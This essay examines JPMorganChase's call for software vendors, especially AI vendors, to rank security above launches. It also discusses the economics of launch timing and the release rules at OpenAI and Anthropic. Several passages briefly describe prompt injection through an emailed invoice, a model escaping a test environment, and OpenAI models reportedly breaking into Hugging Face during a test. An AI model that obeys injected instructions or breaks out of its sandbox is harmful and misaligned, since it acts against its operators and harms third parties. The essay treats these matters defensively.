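# Putting Security Before Product Launches: Secure by Design and Proof of Working Controls at AI Vendors

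## The demand that vendors put security before launches

In April 2025 Patrick Opet, the chief information security officer of JPMorganChase, published *An open letter to third-party suppliers*. He asked the software companies whose products the bank depends on to place security "equal to or above launching new products", and to prove continuously that their protections work instead of relying on a yearly check. JPMorganChase is the largest bank in the United States by assets, so few software companies could ignore the request.

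Most of the letter concerns ordinary business software. AI appears in an example and in a list of things that are making the problem worse. But the argument applies at least as strongly to AI vendors, the companies that supply others with AI models or with products and agents built on them. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending a message or changing a record, as well as producing text.) The bank itself applied the argument to AI vendors in 2026.

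### The argument

Opet starts with how companies now buy software. Under "software as a service", the vendor runs the program on its own computers and customers use it over the internet. Previously, each customer ran its own copy in its own environment, so an attacker who broke into one copy reached only that customer. Now a small number of providers serve almost everyone, and a break-in at one of them can reach all of its customers at once.

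Opet wrote that several of the bank's suppliers had suffered incidents over the previous three years and that the bank had cut off some of them while it dealt with the damage. He did not name them. Banking Dive cited two known cases from 2024. A flaw in a supplier's software let three employees see certain records of retirement-plan participants, affecting more than 451,800 people. In July, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows devices worldwide and disrupted the bank's trading. Neither case involved an outside attacker. They are good evidence that one supplier's mistake affects everyone who relies on it, but weaker evidence for Opet's claim that attackers are profiting from that reliance.

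Opet also argues that vendors competing for market share rush out features and leave protections unbuilt or switched off, while their customers carry the risk. He gives no figures or cases, so this is the observation of a large and well-placed customer. Governments had made the same complaint two years earlier. *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners in six other countries, urged manufacturers to treat product security as "a critical prerequisite to features and speed to market".

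The part Opet calls most critical is about how services connect to one another. Companies used to keep a strict boundary between their internal systems and anything outside. A website or other outer layer received requests from strangers, and the sensitive databases sat well behind it. Modern services cut through that boundary with tokens, which are strings of characters that one system issues to a program and later accepts as proof that the program may come in. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) sets out the rules for the common "bearer" kind, which works much like a hotel key card in that anyone who has the token can use it.

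Opet gives the example of an AI calendar assistant that a company connects to its email system with a read-only role and a token. The assistant saves staff time, but the vendor now holds the token. An attacker who breaks into the vendor and copies it can send the same requests as the assistant. The read-only role offers little protection, because reading the mail is enough to steal its contents. Opet objects that such connections combine two separate checks, who is asking and what they may do, into one, which he calls "single-factor explicit trust". He adds that vendors often guard tokens poorly, that some gain privileged access to customers' systems without clear consent, and that vendors have their own suppliers, whom the customer cannot see.

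Four months later, thieves did something very similar to the customers of a real AI product. Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. The sales-software firm Salesloft ran it, and Drift held tokens for customers' accounts at Salesforce, where many businesses keep their sales and support records. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) described the theft for Google's threat intelligence group and its security firm Mandiant in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. Between 8 and 18 August 2025, an unidentified group used stolen Drift tokens to export large volumes of data from numerous Salesforce accounts, then searched the data for passwords and keys to other cloud services. On 9 August the group also used tokens from Drift's email integration to get into a very small number of Google-hosted mailboxes. Google estimated that more than 700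 organisations were potentially affected, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025).

The thieves used connections that customers had approved, and the investigators reported no flaw in Salesforce's core platform. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, and Salesloft told customers that day to reconnect the two products because of a "security issue". Krebs on Security (2025) pointed out that the notice did not mention that anyone had already stolen tokens. Google warned the public on 26 August.

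The Drift incident supports nearly every point Opet made about integrations. It doesn't support what he wrote about competition, because Larsen and colleagues did not explain how the thieves first got the tokens, and nothing in their account suggests that Salesloft had rushed out a feature.

### What Opet asked for

His first request is that vendors put security before launches. For an AI vendor, a launch is most usefully defined as making a model or product available to users outside the team that built it, including staff of the same company. A developer that gives a new coding agent to all its own engineers for a month's trial has launched the agent, even though no customer has used it. Counting only public releases would leave out a month in which the agent could already reach the company's source code and passwords.

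Opet asked only about security, but AI companies talk at least as much about safety. Security is the protection of systems, data and models against theft, tampering and unauthorised use. Safety is the avoidance of harm from what an AI system does or helps people do. The theft of a customer's chat logs is a security failure, while a chatbot explaining to a paying user how to make a poison is a safety failure that involves no break-in. Some failures are both, as when hidden text on a web page leads an agent to send out private files. The terms are also used inconsistently. In the joint guidance, CISA and its partners use "safety" to mean the protection of customers from malicious cyber activity, which is close to the usual meaning of security. A vendor that promises to put "safety first" may therefore be promising either one.

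The second request is that products should arrive with secure settings, and that customers should be able to see the risks and manage the controls they need. Secure by default means that the protective settings are already on and cost nothing extra. The expanded second edition of CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, which agencies from twelve other countries joined, compares them to the seatbelts that come with every new car. An AI meeting assistant would meet the standard if it could at first open only the meetings it was invited to, and could read the whole calendar only if an administrator chose to allow it. A vendor that charges extra for the log of who read what would fail it. Secure by default is one part of secure by design, the wider principle that a maker builds security in from the start. Experts dispute the exact meaning of secure by design. The second edition extends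 the principle to makers of AI systems and models, but says that some practices may need modification.

Opet's third request is for "continuous, demonstrable evidence that controls are working effectively". A control is a technical or organisational measure that prevents, detects or limits a security failure. The glossary of NIST, the American standards institute, defines *security control* as the "safeguards or countermeasures" that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. Examples include a rule that every token expires after one hour and a requirement that two people approve any download of a customer's files.

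Opet contrasts such evidence with the annual compliance check, in which an outside auditor examines a vendor's documents and a sample of its records and reports whether the vendor met an agreed standard. Suppose the auditor confirms in March that tokens expire after an hour. In May an engineer turns the rule off to fix a customer's problem and forgets to turn it back on. The vendor can truthfully keep showing the March report until the following spring. Continuous evidence for the same control might come from an automatic test that presents an expired token every night and records whether the system refused it. The test would reveal the May change within a day.

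JPMorganChase has since pressed this point harder in *Fortifying the enterprise* (2026), which advises companies to write security duties into supplier contracts and then verify that suppliers are meeting them.

Opet also advised other customers to reject such integrations until better solutions exist. He mentioned some that already do: confidential computing, which uses special hardware to shield data even while a program processes it, and running the vendor's software on the customer's own machines or in its own cloud account. Software security executives welcomed the letter, though some also wanted legal liability.

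The bank has taken a similar approach to outside AI agents. Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts* reported in October 2026 that third-party AI tools may view some of retail customers' account data but may not send money or pay bills. The bank's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, objected in particular to customers giving such tools their passwords, according to NDTV Profit's *JPMorgan's AI Restrictions Explained*. These limits do not remove the danger in Opet's calendar example, where read access alone was enough to cause harm.

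### What AI vendors have to protect

The assets differ by type of vendor. The *AI Controls Matrix*, a catalogue of controls from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, distinguishes companies that develop models, those that build applications on them, and those that supply platforms connecting models to a customer's other systems. Many firms do more than one of these jobs.

Model developers train the models that others build on. Unlike other vendors, which may not have them, developers hold the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying and without the developer's filters. Nobody can revoke stolen weights the way Salesloft revoked stolen tokens. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026), the latest version of the catalogue has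 a new section of 13 controls on model security, covering the protection of weights, the integrity of the model and the security of the systems that run it. Developers who publish their weights don't have to worry about theft, but they still have to make sure that nobody tampers with the file.

Developers also need to secure their test environments, the closed-off systems in which they try out a model before launch. Outsiders must not be able to steal an unreleased model, and the model must not be able to get out. A developer may ask a model to break into a practice server to learn how capable it is. If someone has left a route to the internet open, the model may end up attacking a real server.

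Application makers build a product for a particular job, such as legal research or customer service, usually on another company's model. They hold large amounts of customer data, including typed questions, uploaded documents and stored conversations. They may also hold tokens, as Salesloft did for Drift. A bank that buys such a product has its contract with the application maker, so the model developer is one of the hidden suppliers Opet complained of.

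Suppliers of agents and integrations hold tokens for many customers at once, and their products also have authority, meaning permission to act in the customer's name. JPMorganChase's *Securing the next generation of AI agents* (2026), the bank's sequel to Opet's letter, is mostly about that authority. It singles out agents that process material from untrusted sources, have access to sensitive data, and can act on the outside world. If an agent reads incoming invoices, looks up supplier records and sends replies, an attacker can email it an invoice containing a line that tells it to forward the records to a stranger. In this attack, called prompt injection, the agent treats the line as an instruction and takes only steps it has permission to take. The attacker needs only to send an email, without first breaking into the vendor as in Opet's calendar example. The bank recommends placing controls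 at the point where the agent acts and requiring complete records of its actions that nobody can alter undetected.

Organizations disagree about who should carry this burden. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading model developers, calls the security of agents a responsibility that developers, deployers and users share. That is true as a description, since a customer can always grant an agent too much access, but it is also convenient for the developers. The first principle of CISA and its partners is that manufacturers should take ownership of their customers' security outcomes. Opet's letter is much closer to CISA's view.

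### Three questions in one demand

The requests in Opet's letter raise separate questions, and a vendor can do well on one and badly on the others. They are easy to read as a single demand because he makes them in a few consecutive sentences.

The people who run a company decide whether security comes before a launch, and their priority is visible only when the two conflict, such as when a launch date arrives and the work on token storage is unfinished. Engineers decide what good design is. A vendor could put security first by delaying its calendar assistant for two months and still ship a badly designed version that needs a permanent token for every mailbox in the company. Proof that controls work matters most to people outside the vendor, such as buyers, auditors and regulators. A small vendor may have designed its product very well but have no records to show for it. Another may keep excellent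 records of a control that guards the wrong thing, such as a log of every staff login when the tokens sit in a database that nobody monitors.

Opet's wording leaves the first question partly open. If security ranks above a launch, the unfinished token storage stops the launch, but if they rank equally, somebody still has to choose between them at launch time, with a date already promised to customers. The 2023 guidance was stricter because it made security a prerequisite, which has to be in place before a launch can happen.

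## Why launch dates usually win, and what a delay costs

When a launch date arrives and the security work is unfinished, the company usually launches. Even careful managers feel pressure to launch, because the vendor gets most of the benefit of shipping early and its customers bear most of the loss if somebody breaks in. It is less clear whether early launches are bad for society as a whole, and some economists have concluded that they often aren't.

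### Who pays when security fails

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. One of his examples was fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. The banks in those countries became careless, and an epidemic of fraud followed. American banks spent less on security, but they spent it more effectively and suffered much less fraud.

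Anderson's general lesson was that trouble is likely when the party able to protect a system doesn't suffer if it fails. Software vendors are often in that position. In Opet's example of the calendar assistant, the vendor decides how to store the token, but it is the customer whose mail a thief can read if the token is stolen.

A product's security failures can also harm people who never bought it. In *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), Anderson and Moore recounted the economist Hal Varian's observation that someone might well pay $20 to stop a virus from wiping his own hard disk, but has much less reason to pay if the virus only uses his computer to attack a company's website. A business choosing an AI agent is in a similar position if a hijacked agent would mostly harm the people it sends messages to. Even a careful buyer may therefore put too little pressure on the vendor to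 make the agent secure.

### The reward for being first

Anderson pointed to three features of information markets that favour speed. A product is often worth more to each user when more people use it, the first copy is expensive to make but later copies cost very little, and early customers tend to stay because switching to a rival is costly. A few firms tend to dominate such markets, and a company that arrives late may never catch up. Anderson therefore thought the attitude of "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" was perfectly rational in many markets. Security consultants often complained to him about clients who wanted only as much protection as would fit into one week and $10,000, but he warned against blaming this on stupid management.

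Security can also put off the outside developers a company needs when it launches a platform (a product others build on), because strict access rules make their work harder. Anderson gave this as the reason Windows 95 and 98 had little or no security support. Anderson and Moore wrote that once a platform vendor has captured its market, it tends to add excessive security to lock its customers in.

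These arguments fit some AI products better than others. Training a large model costs a great deal, but answering each question also uses expensive computing, so serving another customer is far from free. A chat assistant also may not become more useful as more people use it. The case is stronger for agents and integrations, because a company that has connected one vendor's agent to its mail, files and sales records would have to redo that work to change vendors. This gives an advantage to whichever vendor connects first. Unfortunately, these are also the products that hold customers' access tokens.

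Buyers could offset this by paying more for secure products, if they could recognise them. Anderson illustrated the problem with an argument about used cars from the economist George Akerlof. Suppose a market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who thinks either kind is equally likely will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars remain, and once buyers notice this the price falls to $1,000.

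Software buyers have the same problem, because any vendor can claim that its product is secure. Anderson and Moore added that often the vendor doesn't know whether the claim is true either. A vendor that spends two extra months on token storage can't easily charge for that work. Opet's request for continuous evidence would help, since a careful vendor could show buyers evidence that a careless one could not.

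### A delay in dollars

An invented example shows how far a vendor's interest can differ from the combined interest of the vendor and its customers. Suppose delaying a launch to finish security work would cost a vendor $30 million and cut the chance of a serious breach over the following year from 6% to 2%. A breach would cost the vendor $100 million and its customers $900 million.

| | Vendor alone | Vendor and customers together |
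|---|---|---|
| Loss if a breach happens | $100M | $1,000M |
| Expected loss after launching on time (6%) | $6M | $60M |
| Expected loss after waiting (2%) | $2M | $20M |
| Saving from waiting | $4M | $40M |
| Cost of waiting | $30M | $30M |
| Net effect of waiting | −$26M | +$10M |

The vendor launches because waiting would cost it $30 million and save it only $4 million. Waiting would leave the vendor and its customers $10 million better off in total. The same conflict arises for any delay that costs between $4 million and $40 million.

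The vendor would wait if it had to bear more than about 72% of its customers' loss, which is the share *s* at which 4% × ($100M + *s* × $900M) = $30M. Real vendors have borne much less, at least historically. Anderson and Moore wrote in 2006 that vendors had so far managed to pass most software risks on to others.

The answer depends heavily on the inputs. If the extra work cut the chance of a breach only from 6% to 4%, the total saving would be $20 million, and launching on time would be the right choice for everyone. Some of the $30 million may be sales that go to a competitor, so the delay may cost society less than it costs the vendor. But the table leaves out what customers lose by going without the product during the delay.

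A vendor's sales staff can list the deals that a delay would lose, but nobody can say with confidence whether the chance of a breach is 6% or 3%. A manager weighing a list of lost deals against a guess will probably favour the launch, even at a company that would bear most of the damage from a breach.

### Who could make the vendor bear more

Liability law is the most direct way to move customers' losses onto vendors. Vendors would then want insurance, but Anderson and Moore doubted that Microsoft could have bought any if the law had made it responsible for software risks. Insurers cope well with house fires because most happen separately, but badly with a flaw in a program that thousands of companies share, since one attack can hit all of them at once. The concentration that worried Opet therefore makes the losses hard to insure as well as large.

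Investors could also punish insecure vendors. Economists test this with event studies, which compare a company's share price just after some news with the price predicted from the wider market's movement. When a software flaw is announced, the vendor's share price falls further if no patch (a repair to software already in use) is ready, if the flaw is severe, or if it exposes confidential information. The fall does not seem to be larger when an outsider, rather than the vendor, found the flaw.

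This pressure is real, but it mostly works after the launch. Investors care about the vendor's own loss, so the share price reflects the $900 million in the example only as far as customers can recover it or take their business elsewhere. A vendor can also avoid the penalty for a missing patch by fixing flaws quickly, without postponing a launch. And many AI vendors have no publicly traded shares.

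### When early release is better for everyone

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a software firm that chooses when to release a product and how much to spend on repairing it afterwards. Writing a patch costs about the same whether a thousand customers install it or a million, whereas a car maker with a faulty brake has to repair every car. A larger market therefore gives a software firm more reason to release early with more bugs and patch later. The two decisions also reinforce each other, because a firm that spends more on patching can release sooner.

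In their model, a monopolist releases its product later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society, which runs against the usual complaint about rushed software. When two firms compete, the one whose product customers value more always releases earlier than the monopolist would. Its first version has more bugs, but customers get it sooner and receive better repairs. The journal version of *Sell First, Fix Later*, from 2006, adds that a software monopolist ships with more bugs than a comparable maker of physical goods but spends more on support afterwards.

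I would not read this as a general defence of insecure launches, because security holes differ from other bugs.

Customers can see an ordinary bug, complain about it, and pay less for the next version. A security hole may stay invisible until somebody uses it, and the loss may then fall on people who had no say in the purchase. Patching the hole also doesn't recover what thieves took through it. Thieves had ten days to export data before Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift tokens. The case for releasing early and patching later is strongest where the harm before the patch is small and reversible. It is much weaker for products that hold customers' files or tokens, and it fails almost completely for model weights.

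*The Effect of Liability and Patch Release on Software Security* (2011) finds that patches can leave society better off, whatever kind of loss the flaws cause, if they cost customers little to apply or the vendor little to develop. Most AI products easily meet the first condition because they run on the vendor's own computers, so customers have nothing to install.

A vendor that bears more of the cost of its own defects, as in the dollar example, will not necessarily launch later. In the model in *Patching the Cloud*, a vendor of hosted software does best by releasing earlier, with more defects, and patching a smaller proportion of them than a vendor whose customers run their own copies. It also makes a larger profit, despite paying more for defects. It may still end up with fewer defects than would be efficient for society, because removing the last few can cost more than the harm they do.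 If this holds for AI vendors, making them pay for more of the damage may not be enough to delay their launches.

### Whether speed helps security

Some people argue that launching early makes software better because users find the bugs. August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, put this into a model. In simplified notation, bugs come to light at the rate

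dD/dt = r(t) × (B − D),

where B is the number of bugs at the earliest possible release date, D is the number found so far, and r is the speed of detection. Before the release, r depends on the firm's own testers. Afterwards it is the number of users, times the share of them who send error reports, times what each one contributes. Suppose the testers find 5% of the remaining bugs each week. If 5,000 customers send reports after the launch and each adds 0.002 percentage points, the rate doubles to 10%.

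Microsoft said that error reports from users helped it address 29% of the errors involving Windows XP, and the programs running on it, in a single update. In the model, early release also hurts the firm, because users suffer attacks and poor performance in the meantime, blame the firm, and adopt the product more slowly. August and Niculescu found that in some cases a firm should delay its release when users report more errors.

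The benefit is smaller for security than for ordinary reliability. A crash produces a report, but an attacker who quietly copies files may not cause a crash at all. Attackers also need to find only one hole. Anderson imagined a product with a million bugs, each of which would turn up on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender with 10 million hours finds about 10,000, or 1% of the total, so there is a 99% chance that the attacker's bug is not among them. (Anderson printed 100,000 and 10%, but his own inputs give the lower figures, which make his point stronger.)

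He suggested two ways out of this trap. One is to remove a whole class of bugs with a single fix, such as a new compiler (the program that turns source code into runnable software) that prevents a common kind of memory error. The other is to make the security-critical part of a system small enough to check thoroughly.

The value of a delay depends on how the vendor uses the time. If an AI vendor spends two months hunting for individual bugs, an attacker's chances hardly change. If it spends them replacing permanent tokens with ones that expire after an hour, most stolen tokens become useless. A drop in risk from 6% to 2% is much more plausible in the second case.

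Disciplined development early on can also reduce the need for a delay. August and Niculescu cite figures for organisations rated on a five-level scale for disciplined software development. Those at the lowest level averaged 7.5 defects per thousand lines of code, compared with 1.05 at the highest. Organisations at the top probably differ in other ways, so discipline may not account for the whole gap.

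A better argument for speed is that a vendor able to release quickly can also patch quickly. Security researchers once disagreed about how much this helps. Eric Rescorla argued that removing one bug from a program with many makes little difference, and that attackers learn from patches. Anderson and Moore reviewed evidence on the other side. Andy Ozment found that different people do rediscover the same flaws in FreeBSD, a widely used operating system, so fixing a flaw can stop attackers from using one they would have found themselves. He and Stuart Schechter also found that the discovery rate for new flaws in its unchanged core fell over six years. That is encouraging for stable software, but less relevant to an AI product that its vendor rewrites every few weeks, since new code brings new flaws.

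Patches can also come too soon. Hiroshima University's *When should a security patch be released?* describes a model that adds the losses from attacks, which grow with every day of waiting, to the losses from releasing a badly tested patch. The total is U-shaped, and the best release date is at its lowest point. The CrowdStrike update of July 2024 showed how large the losses from a badly tested release can be. The paper also notes that discoveries of flaws cluster shortly after a release. A vendor that launches early therefore needs its best engineers available for repairs in the following weeks, when they may already be working on the next launch.

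## Writing a rule that ranks security against launches

A written rule lets a vendor decide in advance what happens if security work is unfinished on the launch date. Such rules differ mostly in how much they leave for someone to decide that day.

### What the ranking can mean

Under strict priority, the vendor does not launch a product that has a known flaw above a set severity. This is the easiest rule to check, because it only requires looking for such a flaw in the list of known flaws on launch day. Managers also don't have to weigh a list of lost deals against a guess about the chance of a breach.

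The usual objection to strict priority is that it would stop every launch, and taken literally it would, because another week's work would make almost any product slightly more secure. Large companies also have very long lists of flaws. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, said in November 2026 that his company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that AI tools were finding flaws on a similar scale across the industry.

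The severity limit makes the rule usable. If one in a thousand of those issues were bad enough to stop a launch, Anthropic would have had about 18 to fix first, which is a lot of work but not endless.

People will then argue about the limit. Security teams commonly rate flaws from 0 to 10, with 9 and above counting as critical, so a product manager could save a launch date by getting a 9.1 lowered to 8.8. A rule about known flaws also rewards teams that don't look for any, so the vendor should require a thorough search as well as a clean list. No vendor can yet promise that an AI agent will resist every prompt injection, and if that weakness alone counted as a severe flaw, no agent that reads outside text could launch. A better limit would depend on what an attacker could achieve. For example, the vendor could refuse to launch any agent that a single hostile email could cause to send out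 a customer's files.

Equal standing means that neither security nor the launch takes priority automatically, and a named executive decides each conflict. The executive can account for cases that a fixed limit gets wrong. For example, a moderate flaw in a product that holds tokens for 700 companies may matter more than a critical flaw in a demonstration with no customer data. But the same executive usually answers for revenue too, and each decision to launch may look reasonable by itself even if the executive decides against security nearly every time. Equal standing is therefore worth little unless the vendor records every conflict and how it ended.

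A risk budget limits how much failure a vendor allows and stops launches once the vendor reaches that limit. The idea comes from site reliability engineering, Google's method of keeping large online services running. A team might aim to keep its service working 99.9% of the time, which leaves about 43 minutes of permitted failure in a 30-day month. Developers can release what they like until outages use up those minutes. After that, they can release only repairs until the service is back within its target. Developers who want to launch late in the month therefore have their own reason to be careful earlier.

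Breaches are too rare and too damaging to budget for in this way. A vendor that allowed itself one breach a year would stop launching only after a theft. It could instead count something more frequent, such as late repairs. For example, it might promise to fix severe flaws within 14 days and allow 60 days of lateness per quarter across all its products. Three flaws that each stayed open for 20 extra days would use up the budget and stop launches. The count is only a rough substitute for risk, since a day's delay on a test server uses as much of the budget as a day's delay on the token database. No budget makes sense for the theft of model weights, because a vendor cannot get them back.

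Under a capability threshold, if tests show that a model can do a specified dangerous thing, the developer takes no further step until specified safeguards exist. That step might be a launch or more training, so the rule can apply long before any launch date. Its main weakness for the purposes of Opet's letter is that it ignores ordinary security failures. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the thresholds concern "severe harm", defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The theft of Drift's tokens would probably fall far short of that. A developer that also sells products to businesses needs a capability threshold for its models and one of the other rules for everything else.

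### Who can stop a launch

Each of these rules needs a release gate, a check that a product must pass before launch, with a named person who can stop the launch. A security chief who reports to the head of product has to ask permission from the person whose launch is at stake. Reporting to the chief executive is better, particularly if the security chief can also go directly to the board.

If a security chief with an absolute veto takes the blame for breaches but gets no credit for good products, they will tend to stop too many launches, and customers will go without those products. A sensible compromise is to let the security chief stop any launch and let only the chief executive overrule the decision, in writing, with a copy to the board. The written record keeps the chief executive from later claiming not to have known about the objection.

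OpenAI gives its safety experts less power than that. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model and recommends whether to launch it, but the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The board may reverse leadership's decision.

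At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with a Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the company's risk policy. The current version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no provision for a disagreement between the two. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve it in advance only if the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are dangerous anyway.

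Launches to a company's own staff need a check too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from closed research environments to use by OpenAI employees, and again before it reaches outsiders.

### Exceptions that expire

An exception is a recorded decision to launch a product that did not pass the gate. Suppose the calendar assistant is ready except that its tokens never expire. A useful record would name the flaw, the customers it exposes, the person who approved the launch and any temporary protection, such as a limit of 50 customers. It would also set an end date with an automatic consequence, because a busy team can otherwise ignore the date. If the vendor hasn't fixed the tokens after 30 days, the assistant stops accepting new customers, and only someone more senior than the first approver can allow more time.

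A 30-day exception makes sense when the vendor can undo the harm or keep it small. Some flaws should not qualify, such as one that would let someone copy a model's weights, since one night is enough time to do that.

Anthropic publishes something similar for its longer-term security goals. Anthropic (2026) recorded in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it had moved the deadline for research into extreme security measures from 15 May to 30 September so that the same people could work on more basic improvements first. In October it reported that it had broadly met the goal, but had put most of its effort into prototypes and had not focused on corresponding physical security. No launch depended on the deadline, so moving it was much easier than missing a launch gate would be.

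A vendor can also reduce its count of exceptions by loosening the rule. In its 2024 review of the first year of its policy, Anthropic found that it had finished a round of model tests three days after the three-month deadline (Anthropic, 2026). It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. That may well have been right, but a company that loosens a rule each time it breaks one will soon have no exceptions to report. Anyone counting exceptions should therefore count changes to the rule as well.

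### Staff and pay

Security work will stay unfinished if everyone who could do it is busy on the next product. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had moved dozens of technical staff from building and running models to security, alignment and related work, and that it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the first group would stay in those roles indefinitely. These are the company's own figures, but such a move is a stronger sign of priorities than a sentence in a policy, because the product teams lose staff immediately.

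Pay can work against the rule. A manager whose bonus depends on shipping by June will press for an exception in May. Microsoft, whose security-first rule is discussed below, has tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. But if bonuses fall whenever the number of severe flaws rises, people will rate fewer flaws as severe. It is harder to manipulate the number of exceptions still open after their end date, or the number of severe flaws that outsiders find after a launch. Security staff should also share the credit when a product launches on time and in good order, or they will have an incentive to block launches.

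### The thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have published the best-known capability thresholds. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities, each with a High and a Critical level. Anthropic's policy uses a different set and has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. Its "ASL-3 protections" include filters against dangerous requests and controls against the theft of model weights. The thresholds that matter most for security are, in shortened form, as follows.

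| Threshold | What the model can do | What the company undertakes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Strong security controls; safeguards against misuse before outside launch, and against a misbehaving model before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and controls that meet a Critical standard |
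| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| Anthropic, new chemical or biological weapons | Replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need | Extend protections of at least that strength to more uses |
| Anthropic, automated research | Replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Complete ambitious security projects, monitor its own AI development closely, publish risk reports with outside review |

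Anthropic also lists what it thinks every developer should do at each threshold. For new chemical or biological weapons, it recommends that developers protect their weights well enough that even well-resourced attackers would probably fail. It commits itself only to ASL-3 or better. Publishing the two side by side is honest, but a customer should rely only on the commitment.

OpenAI's High level has a different problem. The company lists sensible controls, such as strictly limited access, approval by several people for changes to critical systems, and outside audits, but doesn't state how well they must work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes the same complaint about the safeguards against misuse, saying it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". The Safety Advisory Group must judge what is enough case by case, so much of this threshold works as if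 security and launches had equal standing.

Both companies also take rivals' actions into account. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may weaken its own safeguards. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change, and still keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

### OpenAI's rewrite

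On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company said it was doing so because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. In July, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI insisted that the new measures were part of a broader tightening, not just a reaction to the break-in.

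The timing exposed a weakness in the 2025 text. OpenAI had promised to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified suitable safeguards, and it had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But it announced the rewrite eleven days after saying that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a model called Astra (discussed in a later section), so it was writing the standard while its researchers waited to resume work. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, told reporters that work would stay stopped for as long as it took to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. That position is strict, but it would have been easier for OpenAI to hold and for outsiders to check if the requirements had existed a year earlier.

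### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, regardless of what anyone else did. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the commitment.

The company had narrowed parts of the policy before it dropped this promise. In May 2025 it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model to need ASL-3 security, and excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that this security had to withstand. Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal the model hardly changed the risk, because misuse was more likely to come through a trick that let many users get past the filters. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had also abandoned a promise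 to define the next safety level fully before reaching ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the unconditional pledge. Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on all developers together, and that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful company could no longer do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

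In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. He asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. Critics also responded to the argument about rivals, saying that Anthropic knew it had competitors in 2023 and could have made the pledge conditional then.

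Anthropic's reasoning is stronger for safety than for security. If a rival's model will help anyone make a weapon, a pause by Anthropic may prevent little harm. But if thieves take a customer's files from Anthropic, another company's carelessness doesn't reduce the harm to that customer. A vendor that uses this reasoning to justify launching a product with badly guarded tokens is misusing it.

Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both limited to models that cross its automated research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it would wait until it could argue strongly that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer had a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it would wait until its own protections were as good as theirs. But if two rivals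 are level with Anthropic and one of them is careless, Anthropic has no duty to delay, although the pressure to launch would be greatest then.

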